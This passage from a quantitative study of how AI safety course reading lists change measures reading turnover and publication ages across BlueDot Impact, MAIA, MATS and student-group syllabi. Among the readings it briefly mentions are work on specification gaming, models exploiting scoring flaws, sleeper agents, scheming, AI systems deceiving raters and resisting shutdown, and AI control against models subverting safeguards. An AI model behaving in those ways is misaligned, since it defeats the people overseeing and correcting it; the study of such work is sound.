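| Four background claims | Absent | Core | Core | Core | Core | Core | Unknown |
| Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning | Absent | Not core | Further | Core | Absent | Core | Core |
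| Specification gaming (blog post) | Further | Core | Core | Core | Core | Further | Absent |
| Supervising strong learners | Further | Core | Core | Core | Core | Core | Absent |
| Learning to summarise with human feedback | Absent | Core | Further | Core | Core | Further | Absent |

*Zoom In* is a 2020 article by Chris Olah and colleagues about "circuits", small groups of connected neurons that carry out a recognisable step in an image model's processing. The early adaptation lists it as optional and requires a summary of Olah's views instead. By late 2022 Ngo had made the article a core reading and the summary a further one. *Zoom In* stayed core for at least three years and was the only interpretability reading kept in the 2024 changes.

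This reading seems to have stopped being core when the course moved to *Technical AI Safety*. Neither interpretability list includes it, even as a further reading, and the course outline has no third part on interpretability. But BlueDot Impact had also made it core in *Unit 4* of a shorter fast-track course, which had less time for the topic.

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe without a sudden takeover. It was a core reading in every version up to 2023, and the archive lists it in two units. In 2024–25 it became a further reading, and it remains one in the new course. It is the only core reading from both 2021 lists that still appears on any surviving *Technical AI Safety* list.

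*AI safety via debate* remained a core reading for longer but was dropped more abruptly. It stayed on the list when the course cut its oversight readings from ten to four, but the new course doesn't list it at all. The new course's further readings include an introduction to AI debate and two newer research pieces on the method.

The reduced time for oversight may explain this better than any change in the paper's reputation. The new course assigns 25 minutes of core readings in the part that covers the topic, a quarter of the earlier time. The debate paper and *Supervising strong learners* were both optional in *Unit 3* of BlueDot Impact's fast-track course, which has 50 minutes of core readings on oversight and related methods. The same organisation had made at least one of them core in a longer course.

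*Four background claims*, a 2015 essay by Nate Soares on the assumptions behind concern about advanced AI, was in the core by November 2021. It stayed there until at least 2024–25, when BlueDot Impact moved it from the unit on general intelligence to the one on alignment. The part of *Technical AI Safety* that took over most of that material doesn't include the essay, but it could be in one of the three parts missing from the record. In a survival curve, it would be a censored reading that lasted at least three years.

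Cotra's *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* moved in the opposite direction. It was new in 2021, Ngo listed it as a further reading in late 2022, and it became core soon afterwards. As Reynolds summarises it, Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who has inherited a fortune and must choose an adult to manage it. Some candidates want to help, some only want approval, and some want the money. The child has trouble telling them apart, just as a developer might with AI models.

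Cotra's essay is missing from the 2023 archive but is core in 2024–25 and in the new course. It may have been dropped and restored, or the archive may be wrong. Of the 21 core readings in the surviving *Technical AI Safety* lists for the three topics and human feedback, only Cotra's essay was core in any version before 2024.

*Learning to summarise with human feedback* is a more certain case of a temporary demotion. It was core in November 2021, a further reading in late 2022 and core again in both 2023 copies.

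Many of the further readings were former core readings. In 2024–25, the unit on alignment listed twenty further readings, twelve of which had been core in at least one earlier version. The corresponding part of *Technical AI Safety* has four, and only *What failure looks like* was formerly core. Demoted texts thus stayed on the syllabus for a while, but many were later dropped.

### Ideas that outlast their texts

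None of the fourteen readings on the three topics in November 2021 is a core reading on the surviving *Technical AI Safety* lists, though the core readings still cover several of their ideas.

The clearest case is specification gaming, where an AI system satisfies the literal wording of its objective without achieving what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues explained the idea in a 2020 blog post, which was a core reading from November 2021 until 2023 and a further reading in 2024–25. The new course instead covers the idea with two core items, the video *Specification Gaming: How AI Can Turn Your Wishes Against You* and a piece about recent models exploiting flaws in how they are scored. Under the main rule, the original post still counts as lost.

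The organisers changed the core text more often for the idea that training can produce a model that pursues a different goal even if the developer specifies the right objective. The core text on this was the introduction to *Risks from Learned Optimization* in both 2021 lists, the paper by Langosco and colleagues in late 2022, and one by Shah and colleagues in the 2023 archive. By 2024–25 the papers on this problem were further readings, and the closest core text was Cotra's essay.

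Bostrom's chapter also had a replacement in the 2023 archive, a core reading by Turner and colleagues. Ngo had already described that paper as a formal version of Bostrom's argument. If these replacements counted as matches, eight of the nine readings on why alignment is hard would count as retained from late 2022 to 2023, instead of six.

Introductions replaced some of the original sources. Since 2024, the course has started its unit on alignment with *What is AI alignment?*, an article by Adam Jones of BlueDot Impact that is also an episode of the organization's podcast. The unit on oversight starts with *Can we scale human feedback for complex AI tasks?* and the one on interpretability with *Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability*. All three are still core in the new course, but the research papers that followed the second and third are not.

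On human feedback, the new course replaces the illustrated explanation of the method with a "simple technical explanation". It also replaces a long survey of the method's open problems with a shorter piece on its problems for AI safety. The new course keeps only one of the four core texts from 2024–25 but still covers at least three of their four subjects.

Some ideas moved from core to optional reading. Debate went from a core paper to a group of further readings, so both the text and the idea left the core. Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, was core in 2024–25 and is also optional now. Judging ideas by titles can miss some coverage, because an introduction to oversight might discuss debate for several pages. Measuring the survival of ideas properly would require coding the full texts.

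### A test for falling turnover

A simple way to test for a trend is to compare every pair of intervals and count the pairs in which the later interval had lower annual turnover. That would be every pair if turnover fell steadily, and about half of them if there were no trend.

| Intervals included | Pairs in which the later interval had lower turnover |
|---|---|
| All five | 3 of 10 |
| Without the 2024 rewrite | 2 of 6 |
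| Without the change to a new course | 2 of 6 |
| Without either | 2 of 3 |

With all five intervals included, the results lean towards rising turnover, but the evidence is weak because 24% of random orderings of the intervals would lean at least as far that way. Leaving out either the rewrite or the new course gives a similar result.

Turnover seems to fall only if we leave out both, and even then only because it was high at the start. Annual retention was 45%, 71% and 58% in the three remaining intervals. If these rates were put in random order, half of the possible orders would look at least as much like falling turnover. The first rate also comes from the adapted list. If we leave out that list too, only the last two rates remain, and turnover rose between them.

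Leaving out the rewrites, which are the largest changes, also creates a problem for a maintainer who wants to know how long a reading will last, because BlueDot Impact removes readings in rewrites too. Without them, the data show only how much the organisers change between rewrites, and three intervals are too few to estimate that.

### Steady replacement or occasional rewrites

Following fixed groups of readings through the later versions gives a better idea of when the losses happened.

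| Starting list | Readings at the start | Still core in late 2022 | In 2023 | In 2024–25 | In Technical AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Late 2022 | 19 | | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| 2023 | 26 | | | 3 | 0 |

The zeros apply to the surviving lists. All three groups fell below half in the same interval, between 2023 and 2024–25. Their half-lives therefore seem to get shorter: two to three years for the 2021 readings, one to two for those from late 2022, and perhaps less than one for those from 2023. This pattern reflects how long before the same rewrite each group started, so it doesn't show that newer texts went out of date faster.

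The constant rate estimated from the 2021 and 2022 lists, a half-life of 2.4 years, fits the first group well at first. It predicts that about eight of the fourteen readings would remain after two years, and eight did. It predicts about six after three years, but only three remained.

Long-standing readings may have had an advantage in the rewrite. Nine of the 26 readings from 2023 had also been core in November 2021, including all three that survived. Three readings chosen at random would all have come from those nine less than one time in twenty. Any advantage did not carry over to the new course, which has none of the three on its core lists. The two readings it kept on oversight and interpretability were introductions added in 2024.

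The single annual retention rate that best fits all five intervals is about 41%. At that rate, ten or eleven of the 26 readings would have stayed core after the rewrite, instead of three, and about six of the fourteen in 2022, instead of ten. If BlueDot Impact and Ngo had decided on every reading separately, differences this large would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3 between decisions, the illustrative value also used in the Cambridge comparison, they would arise about 6% of the time.

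This evidence for uneven change also depends on the date of the 2023 archive. If the archive is from the middle of the year, the figures rise to about 7% for independent decisions and about a third for correlated ones. A constant rate would then be quite compatible with the data. The remaining difference would come mostly from the year before late 2022, which had relatively few changes.

Even in that comparatively quiet year, 29% of the core readings on these topics were dropped. In this series, the organisers never left the list almost unchanged for long. The apparent single rewrite may have been several smaller ones, because the 2024–25 list came after the March, June and October runs. Three revisions that each kept 49% of the readings would together leave 12%, the same as one drastic revision. Complete lists from March and June 2024 would show which happened, but only the list from after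 all three runs survives.

The data therefore don't reliably show whether readings were replaced steadily or mostly in occasional rewrites, though the losses after 2023 suggest a rewrite. Turnover might also have fallen if BlueDot Impact had kept the same course. By 2023, a maintainer could have seen two fairly high retention rates and concluded that the list was settling down, but nearly all of the readings on these topics left the core soon afterwards.

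## The age of the assigned readings

BlueDot Impact removed most of the 2023 readings within about a year, but this does not show that the course became more up to date, because an organiser can replace a recent paper with an older one. We need the readings' publication dates to measure how the age of the list changed.

### The median from 2021 to 2025

A reading's age here is the year of the version minus the year the text first became public. The lists by Ngo and Reynolds give most of the years up to early 2023. BlueDot Impact lists titles without years, so the dates of the newer readings come from the works themselves.

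The counts cover the core readings of weeks 1 to 6, or the equivalent units, because the topics of the final weeks changed too much between versions. For *Technical AI Safety*, they cover nine parts from units 1 to 5.

| Version | Readings with a known year | Median year of publication | Median age (years) | From the version's own year or the year before | From 2012 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
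| November 2021 | 23 of 24 | 2019 | 2 | 39% | 4 |
| Late 2022 | 30 of 30 | 2020 | 2 | 43% | 4 |
| Early 2023 | 42 of 42 | 2021 | 2 | 45% | 4 |
| 2023 archive | 35 of 35 | 2021 | 2 | 49% | 3 |
| 2024–25, dated to 2024 | 29 of 31 | 2023 | 1 | 59% | 1 |
| Technical AI Safety, dated to 2025 | 24 of 34 | 2025 | 0 | 88% | 0 |

The median stayed at two years until 2023 and then fell. With the governance week included, the November 2021 count has 27 dated readings, the same median, and a recent share of 41%. The early-2021 adaptation probably had a similar median. Of its 21 required readings, 14 also appear with a year in Ngo's lists, and those 14 had a median age of two years. The median of the full list must be two or three years, whatever the ages of the other seven.

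The last row is the least certain. If all ten undated readings were at least two years old, the median would be one year and the recent share 62%. The year of the version is also a guess. Late 2025 seems likely because the training data part of BlueDot Impact's course includes a data poisoning study that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2025, and none of the dated readings is from 2026.

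Counting in whole calendar years makes these figures coarse. The early-2023 cohort started only weeks after the end of 2022, and dating its list to 2022 would lower the median from two years to one. Dating the 2024–25 list to 2025 would raise its median from one year to two, and there is some reason to do so, since *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course*, written by a participant, was discussing week 3 in January 2025. A change of one year in the median is therefore weak evidence of a trend. The rise in the share of recent readings also suggests a shift toward newer work, but it depends on the same dates.

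### What a flat median means

If nobody had replaced any readings after November 2021, the median age would have risen from two years in 2021 to six in 2025. A flat median therefore means the organisers kept adding newer work.

Sixteen of the thirty readings in weeks 1 to 6 of Ngo's late-2022 list had been core in the same weeks a year earlier, and their median age had risen to three years. The median age of the fourteen additions was zero, because nine of them came out in 2022. The median age of all thirty readings was two years.

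The removals had little to do with it. Six dated readings left the core in that interval, and their median age was also three years. Ngo doesn't seem to have singled out the oldest texts, though six readings are too few to be sure.

A flat median age is weak evidence of how many readings the organisers replaced. Suppose two courses assign the same five readings in 2022, one from each year from 2018 to 2022. In 2023, the first course drops the 2018 reading and adds one from 2023, while the second replaces all five with different ones, one from each year from 2019 to 2023. The median age stays at two years in both courses.

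| | Publication years in 2023 | Median age | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| First course | 2019, 2020, 2021, 2022, 2023 | 2 | 20% |
| Second course | 2019, 2020, 2021, 2022, 2023 | 2 | 100% |

The same is true of the Cambridge list. To keep the median age at two years in late 2022, Ngo needed to replace only three of the 23 dated readings from weeks 1 to 6 with new ones. Seven of the 24 readings in those weeks actually left the core.

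BlueDot Impact kept its reading list young by replacing recent texts with even more recent ones, so a young list does not mean that recent readings last. Seventeen of the 35 readings in the 2023 archive were from 2022 or 2023, and only two of them were still core in 2024–25. Four of the eighteen older readings were still core. The full set of 2024–25 lists confirms the low retention rate for that interval, because the eight readings missing from the other units are not core in Unit 1, Unit 5 or Unit 7 either.

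### Old texts among new ones

The readings also vary widely in age, which the median doesn't show. In November 2021, participants read four texts from that year and four from 2012 to 2015. The oldest was a 2012 paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon on the *intelligence explosion*, the idea that AI progress could speed up dramatically once AI systems improve themselves. The other three older texts were Bostrom's 2014 chapter and two 2015 pieces by Soares, *Four background claims* and *MIRI's approach*. *MIRI's approach* explains the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

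The number of old texts stayed at four in late 2022 because Ngo replaced one with another. *MIRI's approach* became a further reading, and a 2015 post by Christiano on the difficulty of inferring human values became core. Editors sometimes add a text that is already seven years old because they want its particular argument.

By 2024–25, *Four background claims* was the only reading from 2012 to 2015 still on the core list. The intelligence explosion paper had become optional in BlueDot Impact's first unit, as had the Bostrom and Christiano readings in the second. In the available parts of *Technical AI Safety*, the oldest core reading with a known date is Cotra's essay from 2021. The early texts became further readings before they disappeared, and the range of publication dates on the core list shrank from nine years to about four.

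The old readings in 2024–25 include two videos from 2017 that explain neural networks, which BlueDot Impact assigned in its first unit. Earlier versions of the course had them in an optional introductory week, which the counts leave out. Without these videos, the median for 2024–25 would still be one year.

In a short unit, the median age can differ from the age of every reading. BlueDot Impact's 2024–25 unit on scalable oversight had four core readings: two papers from 2018, one from 2023 and an introduction from 2024. Their ages were six, six, one and zero years, so the median was three and a half.

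The age of readings also varies by topic, so a change of topics can make a course look newer. In 2023, participants could end the course with either governance or agent foundations, which is mathematical research on how an AI system could reason and act in the real world. The seven core readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 8*, on agent foundations, had a median age of four years, and none was from 2022 or 2023. Reynolds gives years for four of the six core readings in *Unit 7*, on governance, and their median age was one and a half years. The 2024–25 course had no unit on agent foundations.

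*Technical AI Safety* spends more time on subjects with little old literature, which probably explains part of the latest drop in the median age. For example, BlueDot Impact's section on evaluations includes work from 2025 on AI models that resist being shut down. Every version covers interpretability, and the median age of those readings has stayed between half a year and two years. This is weak evidence that the age of readings on a given topic changed less than the totals imply, since each version has only two to seven interpretability readings.

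### How much could growth explain?

Growth in the literature can make a reading list look young, as it can the references in a research paper. If the number of suitable texts doubled every two years, growing about 41% a year, choosing readings at random would produce the median age of two years found from 2021 to 2023. For random choice to produce a median of one year, the number would have to double every year.

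The growth rate is hard to establish. Reynolds points to a database by Riedel and Deibel that tracks AI safety papers from sixteen major institutions outside academia. Counts from it would leave out university research, essays and recorded talks, so the pool of suitable texts could grow faster or slower than the database.

Line's correction for growth depends heavily on the missing figure. The last column below gives the corrected half-life of the editor's interest in a text if the median age of the core readings is two years.

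| If the number of suitable texts doubles every | Random choice would give a median age of | Corrected half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | None: the editor prefers older texts |
| 2 years | 2 years | None: the editor has no preference |
| 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 8 years | 8 years | 2.7 years |

Okamura's figures for preprints in all subjects on arXiv imply a doubling time of roughly eight years. AI safety is a younger field and has probably grown faster, so one of the higher rows is likely to be the right comparison. The lists are also short, which adds uncertainty. For thirty readings with a median age of two years, the standard error is about half a year, so the readings would be consistent with random choice for any doubling time from about one year to three.

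Ngo's further readings are a rough substitute for the missing growth rate, because the same editor considered them worth listing on the same topics. The late-2022 list has 61 further readings with a known year in weeks 1 to 6, if two texts under one entry count separately. Their median age was one year, and 61% were from 2021 or 2022. The core readings had a median age of two years, and 43% were from 2021 or 2022.

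The core readings were slightly older than the texts that Ngo left optional. A difference this large in the shares of recent texts would arise by chance about one time in eight, so it doesn't prove a preference for older work. But it counts against the idea that the core list was young because older texts had lost their value. Ngo seems to have had many new texts to choose from and to have chosen somewhat cautiously among them.

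However, the further readings are not a neutral sample. Some had been demoted from the core, and others may have been there because they were new and Ngo had not yet decided what to do with them. They also include much older texts than the core does, such as Hanson's 2000 paper on long-term economic growth.

### Which date to use

Many of these texts have more than one date, and the date chosen for a single one can change the median age. In the 2023 archive, seventeen of the 35 readings were from 2022 or 2023, one short of a majority. Bommasani and colleagues first posted their report on foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks, in 2021 and revised it in 2022. Reynolds gives the later year. Using that year lowers the median age of the archived list from two years to one.

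Conference publication can make a reading's age ambiguous by several years. Turner and colleagues posted a version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* in 2019, but the conference paper came out in 2021, the year that both Ngo and Reynolds give. Researchers should use the first date to measure how long an idea has been available, and the date of the assigned version to judge whether participants are reading an up-to-date text.

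Reposts cause similar disagreements. Ngo dates Christiano's post on inferring human values to 2015, while Reynolds dates it to 2018, when it appeared on another site. The median is the same with either date because the post is old in both cases, but using 2018 would reduce the number of texts from 2012 to 2015 in the early-2023 list from four to three.

The articles that BlueDot Impact wrote for its own course are a harder case, because they are new texts about older work. One of them, an introduction to scalable oversight, explains how to break a complex task into pieces that people can judge more easily. Participants in 2024–25 also read a 2018 paper on the same approach. If the organisers had replaced the paper with the introduction, that entry in the reading list would have been six years newer without covering a newer idea.

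Five of the 29 dated readings in 2024–25 were articles of this kind. Leaving them out raises the median age from one year to one and a half. If each article counted as at least two years old, like most of the ideas it explains, the median would be two years, the same as in 2021. The fall in 2024–25 may therefore come from the decision to write new introductions rather than a shift to newer research. This explanation works less well for *Technical AI Safety*, because 86% of its dated readings are from 2024 or 2025 even without the three introductions it shares with the 2024–25 course.

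Even the date of an introductory reading can be unclear. MAIA, the student group at MIT, dates an introduction to scalable oversight to 2025, although BlueDot Impact seems to have assigned it in 2024. The later year may be when a new copy was posted on BlueDot's blog.

Some readings have no single date. BlueDot Impact's part on how companies test for safety includes AI Lab Watch, a website that its author could update at any time. The course pages also change. An earlier copy of BlueDot Impact's unit on training had the heading "RLHF and its limits" and a listed time of 15 minutes. Another copy lists the same three core readings under "Teaching AI right from wrong" with a time of 35 minutes. Neither copy has a date, so even a complete set of publication years would not show exactly how old the readings were when participants used them.

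## Other AI safety courses that have been run more than once

The Cambridge series covers one course edited by only a few people, so its high turnover may reflect their habits more than anything about AI safety. Checking this requires other courses with at least two dated versions of their reading lists. Few courses have them, and most of the pairs below cover only some of the weeks.

### Reading groups at MIT, Harvard and Columbia

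MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) ran its reading group in spring 2026 and offered an online version that summer. Both versions have eight weekly meetings and a self-paced introduction to machine learning, and MAIA describes each of these nine units in one line. Only the description of the week on interpretability and evaluations differs between the two terms. In spring, it included tests of what models can do and of what they tend to do, along with audits of their alignment. In summer, MAIA replaced these with "natural language autoencoders" (tools that put a model's internal activity into words), models' awareness of being evaluated, and the detection of deceptive AI.

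Even this overstates the change, because participants in MAIA's *Week 6* that summer still had to learn to distinguish the kinds of evaluation covered in the spring. But the descriptions aren't enough to calculate a retention rate, and the copies used here don't include the core readings from both terms for any week.

They do include the core readings for five of the eight weeks of 2026, four apparently from the spring version and one from the summer. These weeks have 22 core readings. The 21 with dates range from a 2018 video on instrumental convergence in MAIA's *Week 4* to four items from 2025. The median year is 2024, so the median age is two years. Both medians stay the same without *Week 7*, which is on governance.

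About 88% of the dated core readings in BlueDot Impact's newest course were published in the same year as the course version or the year before, compared with 19% of MAIA's. Introductory courses offered at about the same time can therefore differ widely in the age of their readings.

MAIA's reading group derives from Ngo's curriculum, which the student groups at Harvard and MIT adapted together in 2022 with significant help from Ngo. *AGISF adaptation for in person groups* describes eight two-hour meetings in which participants alternate between silent reading and discussion, with no homework. The organisers mostly chose readings of 20 minutes or less and left out governance and inverse reinforcement learning. MAIA still assigns no work outside the meetings.

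Using Ngo's own late-2022 list instead of the adaptation gives a comparison over a longer period. The list has 14 core readings on why alignment is hard and on scalable oversight. Only one of them, the blog post on specification gaming, is core in the five MAIA weeks (in *Week 2*). At least six others are optional there, including Bostrom's argument about power-seeking, which MAIA lists as a 2012 paper.

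One of the 14 readings survived after about three and a half years, which is equivalent to an annual retention rate of 47%. A second survivor, which could be in one of MAIA's three missing core lists, would raise the rate to 57%. Both rates are higher than the 41% that best fitted the Cambridge series, but a single reading changes the rate too much for the difference to be meaningful. The stand-in is also imperfect, because the 2022 adapters may have dropped some of the 14 readings immediately.

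Being one of MAIA's optional readings means little, because the same five weeks have 102 of them, including 39 in the week on control and oversight.

Harvard's student group, which has used the names HAIST and AISST, provides a smaller comparison. There are two versions of AISST's policy syllabus, each with four readings in week 2. Both include a paper on increasingly agentic systems, a short section of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, and Cotra's essay. The fourth reading is other parts of the *Overview* in one version and a 2024 international scientific report in the other, which is therefore probably the later one. Retention is 75% whichever version came first, but the time between them is unknown.

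Columbia's group may provide another pair. *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025) doesn't name the group that wrote it, but the Columbia group's page, CAIAC's *Technical Fellowship*, describes an eight-week course that term with preparatory readings in a "week 0", as in the curriculum. A participant's notes from October 2025 also fit the curriculum. In both, forecasts of AI progress come just before interpretability in week 4, and scalable oversight comes in week 6.

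Weeks 4 and 6 had eight core readings in the spring. *Toy Models of Superposition* was still there in the autumn, according to *CAIAC Papers Week 4* (2025). *CAIAC Papers Week 6* (2025) summarises two more that remained, *AI safety via debate* and an essay by Jan Leike on AI-assisted feedback. The notes also discuss dictionary learning and weak-to-strong generalisation, the subjects of two other spring readings. At least three of the eight readings (38%) therefore lasted about eight months, and probably at least five (63%) did. *Zoom In*, which lasted so long in the Cambridge series, seems to have been dropped.

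Even the spring list may not have been final. An organiser had written beside the paper *Sleeper Agents* that they were "still determining which sections" to assign.

### The MATS discussions

MATS ran its strategy discussions for new researchers in winter 2023–24 and again in summer 2024. The organisers say they largely based the summer readings and questions on the winter ones. For the summer, they cut the number of weeks because winter participants had found it harder to make time later in the programme. They also picked a few core readings for each week, since many participants couldn't read everything.

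In winter, MATS marked some readings as optional, and the rest count here as core. The first six weeks had 36 core readings. The seventh week is left out because attendance was highly optional. The summer list has 11 core readings in weeks 2 to 5, but the copy lacks the core readings for week 1, which was on how powerful intelligence is. The winter week closest to that subject was on whether the world is vulnerable to AI, so the fairest comparison leaves out its five readings too.

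Four of the remaining 31 readings were still core in the summer, or 13%:

- Scott Alexander's essay on forecasting AI from "biological anchors"
- Dwarkesh Patel's *Will Scaling Work?*
- Carlsmith's report on scheming AIs
- an essay by the blogger 1a3orn on how regulation could increase the risk of extinction

Including the vulnerability week would hardly change the result. The summer discussion questions for week 1 mention Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers", the subject of a chapter that was core in winter. If that chapter stayed core in summer, the count would be five of 36, or 14%.

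Much of the loss was due to the shorter list. It had 11 places in the four weeks, so MATS could have kept at most 35% of the 31 readings. Participants had an average of 90 minutes of core reading a week in the four winter weeks with complete reading times, and about 40 minutes a week in the summer. Retention in those four winter weeks is 16% when each reading counts equally, but 24% when readings are weighted by time, because the organisers kept some of the longer texts.

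But MATS also replaced more readings than it needed to. Seven of the 11 summer readings were not on the winter list for weeks 1 to 6, even as optional items. These seven included a thread on X about AI systems deceiving the people who rate them and a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI. The winter list's influence is easier to see in the optional readings, where MATS kept Karnofsky's essay on pausing AI and Epoch AI's page of trends.

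The two versions were also only about half a year apart. Converting 13% to an annual rate would give about 2%, which assumes the organisers would shorten the course just as drastically every six months. This pair shows how much a redesign can remove, but it isn't a good basis for estimating a half-life.

| Course | Versions | Core readings compared | Still core | Median age in each version (years) |
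|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS strategy discussions | Winter 2023–24 and summer 2024 | 31 | 4 (13%) | 1 or 2, then 1 |
| Harvard policy syllabus, week 2 | Two copies, probably from about 2024 | 4 | 3 (75%) | 1, then 1 |
| Probably Columbia, weeks 4 and 6 | Spring and October 2025 | 8 | 3 to 5, perhaps more | 3, then about 3 |
| Ngo's list, then MAIA's | Late 2022 and 2026 | 14 | 1 (7%) | 2, then 2 |

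The ages for MATS and for the last row cover all the dated core readings in the available weeks, not only the ones compared. MATS gives the publication year for few of its readings, so the dates come from the works themselves. The winter median is one year if the list counts as a 2023 version and two years if it counts as a 2024 version.

None of these courses had clearly stopped changing. Harvard's 75% retention rate is based on four readings, so one more replacement would have lowered it to 50%. The ages of the readings look steadier than the retention rates, as they did in the Cambridge series before 2024.

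University courses would be a better test, since their instructors are less likely to start from BlueDot Impact's list. But searches found only one version each of Stanford's CS 120 (2024), Princeton's *COS 598A*, and Barak's graduate course at Harvard (2025). Even with two years of syllabi from Princeton, it would be unclear which readings to count as core, because students choose papers from each week's suggested readings and write at least four responses over the semester.

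### Do the courses assign the same texts?

Even a very stable reading list is weak evidence of a shared core, because two courses could each keep their own twenty readings for five years and have none in common. In marketing, doctoral programmes shared about 6% of their readings on average.

Scalable oversight is the easiest topic to compare, because three courses from about the same time have complete core lists for it.

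| Core reading on oversight | BlueDot Impact, 2024–25 | Student list, spring 2025 | MATS, summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI safety via debate | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI-assisted human feedback (Leike) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervising strong learners | Yes | No | No |
| Can we scale human feedback for complex AI tasks? | Yes | No | No |
| Debating with more persuasive LLMs | No | Yes | No |
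| An untitled video | No | Yes | No |
| When your AIs deceive you (thread) | No | No | Yes |
| The easy goal inference problem is still hard | No | No | Yes |

Three of the nine readings appear in at least two of the three courses, and one appears in all three. MATS may have avoided some obvious choices because it expects participants to have already taken the alignment course. MATS lists the debate paper as optional.

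BlueDot Impact and the spring 2025 list had seven different core interpretability readings between them and shared only *Zoom In*. They overlapped more in the research they covered than in the texts they assigned. The spring 2025 list included *Towards Monosemanticity*, a research paper on breaking a model's activity into understandable parts, while BlueDot Impact assigned the explainer *Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. *Toy Models of Superposition* was core on the spring 2025 list and optional at BlueDot Impact.

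The shared texts did not last long either. None of the three texts on oversight is a core reading in MAIA's *Week 5*, the 2026 meeting on control and oversight. MAIA lists the debate paper as a further reading that week and doesn't list the other two. MAIA and the newest BlueDot course do share a core reading on oversight, but it is the introduction that BlueDot Impact wrote for its own participants.

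A better candidate for a common core is *AI Control*, a paper by Redwood Research on using AI models safely even if they are trying to subvert the safeguards. MATS assigned a post about it in winter 2023–24 but left it out of the available core lists for summer 2024. The spring 2025 list included the paper, and MAIA required it in 2026. It is too recent to tell whether it will stay on reading lists longer than the texts that were already there.

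A text dropped from one course can still appear in another. Ngo had dropped *The vulnerable world hypothesis* by late 2022, but it was a core reading at MATS a year later and was still among MAIA's further readings in 2026. A survival curve based on the Cambridge lists would correctly record its exit from that course, but would underestimate how long people in AI safety kept recommending it.

### Copied lists

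Agreement between courses is evidence of a shared core only if the organisers chose their readings independently. Suppose two organisers each pick 20 readings at random from a pool of 200. On average, they will have 20 × 20 / 200 = 2 in common. If one instead copies the other's list and replaces five readings with new ones, they will have 15 in common, which would look like strong agreement even though one person chose all 15.

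Many student groups copy their syllabi from existing courses. TAISI, the Toronto group, says it made its near-copy of BlueDot Impact's course for ease of access. In early 2025, the organisers of another eight-week group planned to base it roughly on the same course. *AI, AGI, AI Safety* lists their weekly topics, which run from human feedback to oversight, robustness, interpretability and governance, in the same order as TAISI's.

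Organisers could also easily follow the advice to copy, because the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) listed Ngo's alignment curriculum and the version for reading during meetings.

Other copies have no such acknowledgement, but the connection is clear from their wording. Brown's student group, BAIST (2024), and AI Safety UCI (2026), at UC Irvine, introduce their programmes with nearly identical paragraphs and list the same six preparatory resources in the same order. AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* shares several sentences with the Columbia group's page, from the opening line to the prerequisites.

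Shared mistakes are also evidence of copying. Ngo's late-2022 list and the spring 2025 list both misspell the lecturer Hado van Hasselt's name as "von Hasselt". Two organisers could make that mistake independently, but the lists share so many readings that copying is more likely.

An unusual selection of texts is stronger evidence that two syllabi are related than a spelling mistake is. The spring 2025 week on goals has seven core and further readings. Six of them are the complete set of further readings in MAIA's *Week 3*, and the seventh is one of that week's recommended readings. All four further readings from the spring 2025 week on AI's trajectory are also in MAIA's *Week 1*. Either MAIA used the spring 2025 list or both lists come from an earlier one. The six core readings they share, including *Specification gaming* and *Sleeper Agents*, therefore can't be counted as having been chosen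 twice independently.

Courses can also influence each other. HAIST describes its technical curriculum as a much shorter version of BlueDot Impact's, and says that the two "have co-evolved" because the organisers exchange ideas about once a semester. If BlueDot Impact adds a reading that HAIST already uses, the overlap increases without an independent decision to use the text. It would be hard to tell from the lists who had the idea first.

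One remedy is to group lists that share a source into families and count each family once. The BlueDot, Toronto, Harvard, MIT and spring 2025 lists would form one family, probably with those at Brown and Irvine. MATS would be the only other family with a usable pair of versions, and it is not fully separate because it builds on the alignment course. Among the oversight readings, *Weak-to-strong generalisation* and Leike's essay appear in both families, so they have better support as shared readings than the debate paper does.

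Cotra's essay shows how much the grouping matters. It was a core reading at BlueDot Impact in 2024–25, on the spring 2025 student list and in both copies of the Harvard policy syllabus. All three organisations belong to the Cambridge family, so their agreement is not independent. MAIA, another member of the family, had made it a further reading by 2026.

Copies can also make readings seem to last longer, because the groups that use them don't always follow changes to the original. BlueDot Impact's 2023 unit on reward misspecification included *Specification gaming*, *Learning from Human Preferences*, *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* and *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*. BlueDot Impact no longer had any of them as core readings in 2024–25, but all four were core on the student list in spring 2025. A survival curve that combined the courses would count these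 texts as still in use, even though the course they probably came from had already dropped them from its core list.

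## What course designers say about why readings were replaced

Comparing reading lists can show that BlueDot Impact dropped a text that a student group still assigned, but not why. BlueDot Impact gave some of its reasons in published reviews and change notes for its 2024 courses, and Ngo explained a few earlier choices in the curriculum and in replies to readers. Newer research is only one of the reasons they give.

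### A demotion in 2021

The participant who objected to Ngo's week 2 readings in late 2021 was reacting to Ngo's decision to move *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* from the required to the optional readings. The participant hadn't found the essay very convincing and didn't disagree with the move, but before joining the course had never considered that an AGI might not have large-scale goals. None of the remaining required readings raised that possibility.

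Ngo agreed that the week needed a reading on this question, but was not completely happy with any of the posts about it. He first thought of using his own *AGI safety from first principles*, but decided that Carlsmith's report covered the question better and chose that instead.

Ngo seems to have thought the essay was a weak treatment of a question that still mattered. Nothing in the exchange suggests that it had gone out of date or that newer findings contradicted it. A retention count would record it as a lost reading whatever the reason.

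In the same discussion, the organiser of RAISE, an earlier attempt at an AI safety course, was surprised that the Cambridge course had succeeded by using existing texts instead of new ones. Ngo replied that he hadn't had time to write many. An early reading could therefore become core because it was the best explanation available, and lose its place once somebody wrote a better one.

### What the ratings decided

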